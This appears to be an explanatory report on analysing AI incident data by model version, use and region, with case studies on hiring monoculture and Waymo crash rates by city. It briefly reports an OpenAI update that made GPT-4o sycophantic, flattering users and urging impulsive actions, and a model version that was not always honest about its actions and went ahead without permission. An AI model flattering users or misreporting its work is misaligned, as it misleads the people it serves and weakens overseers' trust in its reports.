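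Incident records often describe the aftermath better than the technical cause. Richards and colleagues followed a case at a New Jersey high school where students had reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. Parents organized meetings, the school promised to educate students about AI misuse, and the police opened an investigation but struggled because nobody could produce the images. A lawmaker could learn from this case where victims had no remedy, even without knowing how many other schools had the same problem.

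Reading the reports is more informative than counting them, even for the robotaxi entries. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses them to reconstruct the main changes in California, from Waymo's first entry in February 2016 to Cruise's first appearance in the database in June 2022 and its withdrawal from the market after the October 2023 accident. The researchers did this in hindsight, and they already knew the industry and had the collision data. Their reconstruction still included the suspension that the monthly counts had missed, because the articles reported that Cruise had stopped driving.

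## The case that AI failures follow models and uses more than places

Sorting even a complete record of AI incidents by place might reveal little. Power outages cluster on some coasts because the wires, trees and storms are there, and a hurricane in Louisiana doesn't cut the power in Oregon. A company that hosts a chatbot can run the same model for customers everywhere, so a bad update can reach Louisiana, Oregon and Indonesia on the same day. If most AI failures spread this way, a map of them would largely show where the users live, and a breakdown by model version or type of use would be more informative.

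### An update that reached everyone

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes.

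| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that something was wrong and, late that night, changed the standing instructions that the model receives |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o for free users before paying users, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The order depended on users' subscriptions rather than their countries.

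The cause was also unrelated to geography. In one stage of training, software scores a model's answers using several reward signals, and the model shifts towards answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

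OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. The results of its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

The update is good evidence of a worldwide fault, but not of equal harm everywhere. OpenAI's account includes no count of people harmed, by country or otherwise. Flattery probably does more damage to someone in a mental health crisis than to someone asking for a recipe, so harm could be concentrated in one group even when everyone gets the same faulty model.

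After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. The fault clearly lay in that version of the model, although a fault caught before release may never reach an incident database.

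A model's name doesn't always identify the version closely enough. Willison explains in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that a change to the software that runs Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 worsened its answers to some requests for 56.5 hours in August 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes to Anthropic's coding tool. Each affected a different part of the tool's traffic at a different time, so users reported very different symptoms, though the underlying model hadn't changed. A record that listed only the model's name would have grouped all three faults together and mixed them with normal use.

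Counting complaints by country can make a shared fault look local. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026, *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from the United States and 2,800 from India. That twelvefold gap could come entirely from differences in how many people were using ChatGPT at the time and how likely they were to complain.

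### When many employers share one model

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as many farms may plant the same crop and lose it to the same disease. Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 6.4% of the people who apply to all three are rejected by all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the employers use the same software with the same settings, that share rises to 40%.

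Each employer rejects 40% of applicants in both cases, so neither the average nor a breakdown by employer or city would reveal the difference. Like SAIFI for the customers on the rural road, these rates don't show what happens to each individual.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, set out a theory in which sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a bad update. In a small example, two employers each want to hire one of three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either of them. The employers choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. An employer's own list is in the right order 60% of the time and in a random order otherwise. Both can instead buy the same list from a vendor whose software gets the order right 63% of the time and produces a random order otherwise.

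| Average value of the person hired | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own lists | 66.00 | 66.00 |
| Only Employer 1 buys the software | 67.18 | 65.55 |
| Both buy the software | 65.75 | 65.75 |

Each employer does better by buying the shared list, whatever the other does. But when both buy it, both hire slightly worse people than they did with their own, less accurate lists. A mistake in the shared list affects both hires, whereas an independent second list gives the second employer a chance to find a good candidate the first overlooked.

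Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the employer that hires later must do better when the earlier employer's ranking is less accurate.

The loss in the example is tiny, and it disappears if the software is right more than 64% of the time. Similarly, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that relying on many algorithms makes better use of information than relying on one, provided that the one is only about as good as each of the many. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.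 But a small total loss could still fall on a few people who get no job.

### Tests of shared failure

For years nobody had tested this on real decisions across many employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that are supposed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model then recommends for or against each applicant. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because a recruiter is unlikely to look further.

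| Positions applied for | Rejected for all of them | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% |

The last column is a rough calculation that applies the average rejection rate to every position. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rate and also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

They then ran the same check on an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, which probably shared few screening vendors. The share rejected everywhere closely matched what independent decisions would produce. They take this as a sign that the shared vendor caused the excess at pymetrics.

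That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fictitious applicants were meant to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, so even unconnected employers would often turn down the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say how much of the excess reflects differences in quality.

A simulation suggests that few people, if any, would be rejected by every model. Pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants on jobs they hadn't applied for, and each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 of 495 models. But an applicant would have to apply for about 25 positions to cut the chance of being rejected from all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

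The same data show how a total can hide a problem. US regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate of the group selected most often and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Grouping positions by occupation hid most of these failures, so even a breakdown by use can be too coarse.

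Switching to another vendor's language model may not provide much independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

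Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 employers, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. Even when employers chose their language models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But a high rate of exclusion doesn't by itself prove a shared error, because all 20 employers used the same job description. If every model had ranked applicants perfectly, the employers would all have interviewed the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would have got no interview.

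In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that this distinction can change how much excess agreement is found between models. Two students who both miss the hardest question on an exam haven't necessarily copied from each other. Jo and colleagues therefore used a method from educational testing that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. With this method, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

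That doesn't settle the matter, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the method counted their shared mistakes as evidence of hard questions and found almost no correlation. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that these data can't show whether the models are independent or too alike for the test to work.

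If the models share a flaw, incidents should follow the models, and if some tasks are hard for every model, they should follow the tasks. Neither explanation gives much reason to sort incidents by place, so someone sorting them may not need to know which is right.

### Why places can still differ

A shared model doesn't guarantee the same results everywhere. The sepsis tool performed unevenly across hospitals, and language models perform unevenly across languages. Even pymetrics trained its models partly on local data, which each employer supplied from at least 50 current employees in the role. Employers also used the recommendations in different ways.

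Laws also change what a product does. In January 2026, after a global backlash against sexualized images that Grok had made of women and children, the social media platform X announced new limits on the chatbot. It blocked all users from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. But it blocked the generation of such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", DW reported. These include the United Kingdom, according to TechSpot, so a request that fails in London might succeed in a country without such a law.

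Human oversight varies too. The same facial recognition error could lead to a wrongful arrest in a police department without Detroit's new rule on independent evidence. For tools like this, local procedure may matter more than the version of the software.

Region can be a useful stand-in for causes that nobody has recorded. Suppose a chatbot has 10 incidents per million conversations in Spanish and one per million in English, wherever the user lives. Spanish accounts for 40% of conversations in Region A and 5% in Region B.

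Region A: 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 1 = 4.6 per million

Region B: 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 per million

Region A looks three times as dangerous as Region B, but the difference would disappear if an analyst could separate the conversations by language. An analyst without language data would be right to investigate Region A. However, a remedy for Region A alone would leave out Spanish speakers in Region B, who face the same risk, much as strengthening power lines only in coastal states would leave out West Virginia.

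### Four locations for one fraud

Sorting by region also requires deciding where an incident happened, and that question can have four reasonable answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia. Social media advertisements for a fake dating agency led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent the men to Telegram, where scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them to pay for a series of "tasks".

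| Whose location | In this case | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The men who lost money | Indonesia |
| User | The scammers who used ChatGPT, and the men who talked to the chatbot | Very likely Cambodia, and Indonesia |
| Deployer | The OpenAI customer behind the chatbot | Very likely Cambodia |
| Developer | OpenAI | United States |

The deployer is whoever puts an AI system into use in a product or service. In this case, the deployer was part of the criminal network. The user's location is ambiguous because the victims also used an AI system. A database could correctly file the scam under any of the three countries.

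Other cases are even harder to map. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) covers a scam, also probably run from Cambodia, whose messages were in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole, so its victims could be in many countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports signs that some people running another Cambodian network may have been trafficked and forced to work there. A map of victims might then need to include Cambodia too.

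Which location matters depends on the purpose. An Indonesian consumer agency deciding whom to warn needs to know where the victims are, while police need to find the scammers. For fixing a weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards, the model version and the kind of misuse matter much more than OpenAI's location. Combining the four locations in one country field would make the totals hard to use for any of these purposes.

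### Which breakdown to choose

People who want one corrected total need few divisions beyond type of harm and period. Those who want to break the total down would start with deployment setting, language and user group, such as teenagers, and add region where exposure is known. Those who distrust present records would avoid ranking regions, though they might accept a trend within one region if the share of incidents recorded there is steady. Those who think failures follow shared models would divide first by model version and then by setting, and use region to check for local causes.

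Rates by version and region would help decide between them. This invented example gives incidents per million uses before and after an update, with the same mix of uses throughout.

| Region A, old version | Region A, new version | Region B, old version | Region B, new version | Most useful breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None of these |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | Version |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | Region, or a cause that varies by region |
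| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Version and region together |

For the last two rows, the analyst would next compare people in the two regions who share a language and user group and use the system in the same setting. If their rates match, the region was only a stand-in for those factors. If a gap remains, the analyst should look at local law, oversight or data. The first row could still hide a badly affected group within both regions, so it supports a single total only if rates are also similar across settings, languages and user groups.

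Comparing versions has a practical advantage over comparing countries. When a company replaces a model overnight, each country's newspapers, courts and habits of complaint stay the same, so the capture rate may hardly change. The comparison works best before the fault becomes news. Once journalists were writing about a sycophantic ChatGPT, users had a name for the problem and more reason to report it, so complaints could have risen even as OpenAI was withdrawing the update.

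## Robotaxi crashes by city

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, publishes how many miles its cars drive in each city. It must also report their crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate for each city and check whether any is much worse than the overall rate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo with human drivers for the years up to 2024, and Waymo publishes its own comparison up to June 2026. In both, Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers overall. But San Francisco's result is the second-weakest of four cities in the paper and, for injury crashes, the best of five in Waymo's comparison.

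### What companies must report

Since 2021, the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order. A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. For the first four years, companies had to report even a scratch, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

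An amendment raised the reporting threshold on 16 June 2025. Companies must now report a crash without injuries if it caused more than $1,000 of property damage (Waymo, 2025). Below that amount, they must report it only if it involved a single vehicle or if their own car hit something. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that self-driving crashes per mile fell between 2024 and 2025, but part of that fall may come from the new threshold. The amendment also dropped the crash's address and ZIP code from the form, though NHTSA restored the ZIP code that September.

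The order doesn't require companies to report miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies don't, so outsiders can't tell how often the other companies' cars crash. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count in the study, 32 of them in San Francisco, but without Cruise's mileage the researchers couldn't tell whether that was high for the distance its cars drove.

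### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

Human drivers report far fewer of their minor crashes than robotaxi companies do, so a per-mile crash rate based on all the federal reports would make robotaxis look much worse than they are. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police.

| What remained, July 2021 to December 2024 | Number |
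|---|---|
| Records from all companies | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation on | 736 |
| Crashes that a person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo with no human driver | 64 |

Many of the duplicates arose because two companies, such as Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had to report the same crash. The next step removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or involved a car under manual control. Two more reports had too little text to judge.

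For the remaining 736, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They accepted an answer if two of them agreed, and discussed the rest. They answered yes for 80, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They then checked these answers against the federal data, which mentioned police involvement for 68% of the yes group, 42% of the maybe group and 16% of the no group, so their judgments seem reasonable, if imprecise.

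The study counted every "maybe" as a crash, which works against Waymo. Of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, 39 were maybes. Counting only the other 25 would put its rate 88% below the human rate instead of 68%. It is therefore much more certain that Waymo's overall rate is below the human rate than how far below it is.

### Four cities, 64 crashes

The table gives crashes per million miles. Both the Waymo and human rates exclude freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate in those years. The 95% intervals are based on the Waymo crash counts and treat the human rates as exact, because each human rate comes from tens of thousands of crashes.

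| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 84% to 66% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 89% to 37% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 58% to 4% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.555 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |
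| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 75% to 60% lower |

Waymo had only two crashes in Austin, too few to show whether its overall average hides a worse crash rate there. Its Austin rate was 2.8 times its overall rate, and Austin was the only city where it did worse than human drivers. But human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 crashes over the same miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate, and with one more, 55% above it.

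The interval for Austin comes from asking which true averages could plausibly produce a count of two. If the average for those miles were 0.242 crashes, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more. If it were 7.22, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer. Dividing both by the miles gives:

Lower limit: 0.242 ÷ 0.555 = 0.44 crashes per million miles

Upper limit: 7.22 ÷ 0.555 = 13.0 crashes per million miles

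The human rate of 3.48 lies well between them, so we can't tell from these data whether Waymo was much safer or much more dangerous than Austin's drivers.

Adjusting for the mix of cities hardly changes the overall result. San Francisco accounts for 32% of Waymo's miles but only 12% of the human miles, a difference that could have distorted the comparison, as growth in low-risk use did in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there gives 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

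The San Francisco result, however, depends on which years are compared. Waymo drove most of its miles there in 2024, when the human crash rate was 2.03, down from 2.72 the year before. Matching the years gives about 34 expected crashes against the actual 25, a reduction of only 27%, with an interval from 53% lower to 8% higher. But the human rate fell because the estimate of human miles jumped by 29% in one year, and Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports miles. Waymo's overall reduction is 69% when both city and year are matched, so the adjustment changes the overall figure little despite its effect on the San Francisco figure.

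### How San Francisco went from weak to strong

Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles, more than five times as many, and also include Atlanta. The rates below are crashes with any reported injury per million miles. An airbag deployment in any vehicle in the crash counts.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury rate | Human injury rate | Reduction in injury crashes | Reduction in airbag crashes |
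|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% |

San Francisco now ranks first for injuries relative to the human benchmark because its benchmark is so high. Waymo's own injury rate there is no better than its average. Austin, which had looked like the problem city, now has Waymo's lowest injury rate. Human rates range from 1.95 to 6.71 across the cities, a factor of 3.4, while Waymo's range from 0.52 to 0.86, a factor of less than 1.7.

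Part of the reversal comes from counting injuries instead of all crashes that could be reported to the police. In the IIHS study's injury figures, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, 78% lower in Los Angeles and just over 80% lower in Phoenix. Changing the outcome measured, with the same cars, years and researchers, removes most of San Francisco's disadvantage. San Francisco's figure is based on only five Waymo injury crashes, but the human side of the comparison explains why the change is so large.

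California law requires police agencies to pass on reports of injury crashes, but *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reports that some agencies pass on only part of their property-damage crashes, or none. In the IIHS data, injury crashes make up 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco area and 41% in Austin. Both places have a $1,000 threshold for reporting damage to police. If San Francisco's true share were the same as Austin's, its human crash rate would be about 3.1 instead of 2.4, and Waymo's rate there would be 50% lower than the human rate instead of 35% lower. The shares may differ for other reasons, such as more pedestrians in San Francisco, so this estimate is rough. Arizona's threshold is $300, which probably makes Phoenix's human drivers look worse than those in the other two cities.

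The human benchmarks themselves differ even more. For injury crashes in San Francisco, IIHS has 1.28 per million miles and Waymo has 6.71. Waymo increases its benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Removing that correction (multiplying by 0.68) makes the two sources easier to compare:

| City | Waymo's human injury rate | Without the correction | IIHS's human injury rate |
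|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The two sources nearly agree on Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by more than a factor of three on San Francisco. Much of that difference probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the city itself during the study. Teoh and colleagues chose the wider area because its boundaries and mileage are easy to obtain, and they acknowledge that it doesn't match where Waymo drove. Waymo starts from county data and then adjusts for the streets its cars use.

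Waymo's benchmark is the better match for comparing Waymo with people who drive on the same streets, even though the company has an obvious interest in the result. The 35% figure for San Francisco is probably too low. The correction for unreported crashes is more debatable because it is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in Los Angeles would be about 49% instead of 65%, while San Francisco's would still be 85%.

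The later period matters most for Austin, where Waymo had driven about 38 times as many miles by June 2026 as in the IIHS study. It matters less for San Francisco, where the injury reduction was already 90% in Waymo's figures through December 2025. The city's human benchmark (7.47) and Waymo's own rate (0.77) were both higher then.

The order changes again for other outcomes. Atlanta comes first for airbag crashes. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta all show a 100% reduction, because Waymo had none there. The Atlanta result is weak evidence. The human rate implies only 1.9 such crashes over Waymo's miles there, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

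### Adjusting a benchmark to the streets

A robotaxi company goes where its customers are, which often means busy streets where everyone crashes more. Chen and colleagues, all Waymo employees, describe the adjustment that Waymo uses. They divide each county into map cells of about 1.3 square kilometres, calculate the human crash rate in each, and average these rates according to where Waymo drives:

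adjusted benchmark = (Waymo miles in each cell × human crash rate in that cell, added up over all cells) ÷ (total Waymo miles)

A location-adjusted benchmark estimates how often human drivers would crash if they spread their driving across the city as Waymo does. For example, if human drivers had six crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere, the benchmark would rise with the share of Waymo's miles driven downtown.

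| | Share of miles downtown | Share elsewhere | Human crash rate with this mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 20% | 80% | 2.8 |
| Robotaxis | 70% | 30% | 4.8 |

A robotaxi company with 3.0 crashes per million miles would look 7% worse than human drivers when compared with the plain county average, but 38% better when compared with the adjusted average.

The real adjustments are smaller. Using 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024, Chen and colleagues found that the adjustments raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in the Phoenix area, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles, the effect ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. Even the largest adjustment would explain less than half of the remaining gap between Waymo's and IIHS's benchmarks for San Francisco, so whether a benchmark covers the county or a wider region probably matters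 more.

The benchmark also shifts as a service grows. San Francisco's benchmark fell from 7.47 to 6.71 in six months, during which Waymo added 28.9 million miles there. If nothing else changed in the calculation, the new miles were on streets with a human injury rate of about 5.3, so Waymo was expanding onto safer streets. A drop in Waymo's raw crash rate over those months would partly reflect that change.

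Risk also varies by time of day, but Chen and colleagues could adjust for this only in San Francisco because they had no suitable data for the other cities. The adjustment used 2016 traffic estimates and changed the benchmark by between −2% and +16%. The cells are fairly large because police reports don't always give a crash's exact location and traffic counts for small streets are incomplete. Two streets in the same cell could differ greatly in risk, and the method wouldn't adjust for Waymo driving more on one of them.

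The adjusted benchmark still includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. As Teoh and colleagues point out, it measures Waymo against how people actually drive, which is a lower standard than careful driving.

### Borrowing strength from other cities

Someone who needs an estimate for Austin after two crashes could trust Austin's own rate, which is mostly chance, or ignore it and use the overall rate, which assumes that Austin is typical. Partial pooling is a compromise that insurers have used for decades under the name of credibility theory:

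estimate for a city = Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the overall rate)

Z is the weight on the city's own data, between 0 and 1. In the standard version, it depends on miles:

Z = miles ÷ (miles + K)

K = (variation within cities) ÷ (variation between cities' true rates)

K is the number of miles at which a city's own data get half of the weight. If cities really differ a lot, K is small and a city's own record soon dominates. K is large when most of the differences look like chance, and every estimate then stays close to the overall rate.

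Take two cities that both have five crashes per million miles, where the overall rate is three and K is five million miles.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10 | 100 |
| Miles (millions) | 2 | 20 |
| Own rate | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% interval for own rate | 2.4 to 9.2 | 4.1 to 6.1 |
| Weight on own rate (Z) | 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29 | 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80 |
| Estimate | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Both cities have a raw rate of five, so a ranking by raw rates would tie them. City A's ten crashes are compatible with the overall rate of three, so its estimate moves most of the way to three. City B's estimate stays near five because its hundred crashes are not compatible with the overall rate.

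*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. Its rates are much higher than those in the IIHS study because they include minor crashes.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
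| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

The weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. Austin's own rate is 3.5 times Phoenix's, but its estimate is level with San Francisco's and Los Angeles's because it has only 7.3 million miles. With a similar K, Austin's half a million miles in the IIHS study would get a weight of about 1%, so its estimate would nearly equal Waymo's overall rate.

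Pooling protects against false alarms, but it can also delay a real one. If Austin's streets really were that dangerous for Waymo, the city's pooled estimate would take tens of millions of miles of driving to reflect it. So anyone watching for a new problem should look at the raw count and its interval as well as the pooled estimate.

Partial pooling can't correct a wrong denominator either. Jang had to estimate each city's miles, and did so by dividing the total for the period according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven by December 2025. This method understates the miles in cities where Waymo had grown recently. Waymo's total for Austin rose from 10.7 million miles in December 2025 to 21.1 million in June 2026, so it probably drove well over Jang's estimate of 7.3 million there during the period. If the true figure were 12 million, Austin's rate would be 6.2 instead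 of 10.2, close to the overall rate of 5.6. Phoenix, where Waymo has operated longest, probably has too many miles in the table and therefore too low a rate. Some of the variation between cities that determines K may come from these errors in the mileage estimates.

Jang also tested how well data from three of the cities predict the fourth. Models that allowed each city its own rate did far better than one that gave all four the same rate, and most of the difference came from Phoenix. An extension that gave more weight to cities with similar streets, such as San Francisco when predicting Boston, did no better than treating all cities as equally similar. Jang's simulations suggest that detecting an advantage from the extension would take about twelve cities.

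Jang's fuller model also estimates an effect for each version of Waymo's software, and these effects vary much more than those for cities. At face value, the estimates mean that the most common version crashes about 14 times as often as an older one on the same hardware. That would strongly support the view that failures depend more on the AI model than on the place, but I doubt the difference in safety is real. Waymo doesn't publish miles by software version, and Jang describes dividing the miles only by city. A version could have the most crashes simply because it drove the most miles.

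The model's predictions for new cities are another reason for doubt. Its middle estimates for Boston, Denver and Miami are between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, but all four existing cities had at least 2.9. Waymo combines all versions in its safety figures because it says splitting the miles would leave too few for reliable comparisons. Publishing the 271 million miles by version would at least let others check that.

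### Types of crash, without any miles

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studies what kinds of crashes self-driving cars have. This requires crash reports but not mileage data, so the analysis can include every company. Jang collected 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and compared the 828 from before 2025 with a national sample of crashes reported to the police. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified each crash by type using the company's description.

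Two differences between driverless and human crashes appeared under every definition that Jang tried. The share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was less than half the human share. The share involving a single vehicle was between about a fifth and a little over half of the human share. The model's crash types matched the coded federal data only 74% of the time, but its errors on single-vehicle crashes made that difference look smaller. The federal data have no code that Jang could use to check the result for turns directly.

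Rear-end crashes show the clearest contrast. Among human drivers, each such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1. For driverless cars it was 0.12, or about one crash as the striking vehicle for every eight as the struck one. Companies other than Waymo had a similar ratio of 0.14, though with very few crashes. This method uses how often a car gets hit as a proxy for how much it drives. If robotaxis brake abruptly and other drivers hit them more often as a result, the ratio will make them look safer than they are.

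The IIHS rates help here because they are per mile driven. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The 40% figure is uncertain enough that there may be no real difference, but it gives no sign that Waymo's braking causes extra crashes.

The share of crashes of each type can't show whether a company crashes more or less than human drivers. In Waymo's figures to June 2026, front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of its injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Yet Waymo had 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark, with 88 against an expected 169. Their share is large because the reduction was even greater for other types. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, for example, against an expected 404. Waymo uses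 a similar set of eleven crash types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

This method can't settle the dispute over cities either. The national sample of human crashes doesn't identify cities or even states, so it has no separate data for San Francisco or Austin to compare with.

Jang also found two problems in the federal data that could distort any breakdown. Reversing collisions seemed ten times as common among driverless crashes when a tow of any vehicle counted as a sign of severity. The excess vanished when only a tow of the other party's vehicle counted, because robotaxi companies often tow their own cars after minor damage. Selecting reports that list no driver leaves almost only Waymo's, because Cruise described its driverless cars as having a remote operator.

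About half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Someone was injured in 14% of the crashes with an empty car, 44% of those with passengers and 66% of human-driver crashes. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that its crashes that set off an airbag, which don't depend on having passengers, have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes.

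### Is any city worse than the average?

Waymo's overall injury rate of 0.67 is an average, so one city could have had a rate several times higher, and only city figures could rule that out. Los Angeles has the highest rate of the five cities. It accounts for 25% of the miles and about 32% of the injury crashes, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 5.1 for outage time in South Carolina in 2024. Multiplying rates by miles gives about 58 injury crashes in Los Angeles, 55 in San Francisco, 52 in Phoenix, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. If all five cities had the same true rate, chance alone would produce differences at least this large nearly one time in five, so these figures are not good evidence that any of the cities is especially dangerous.

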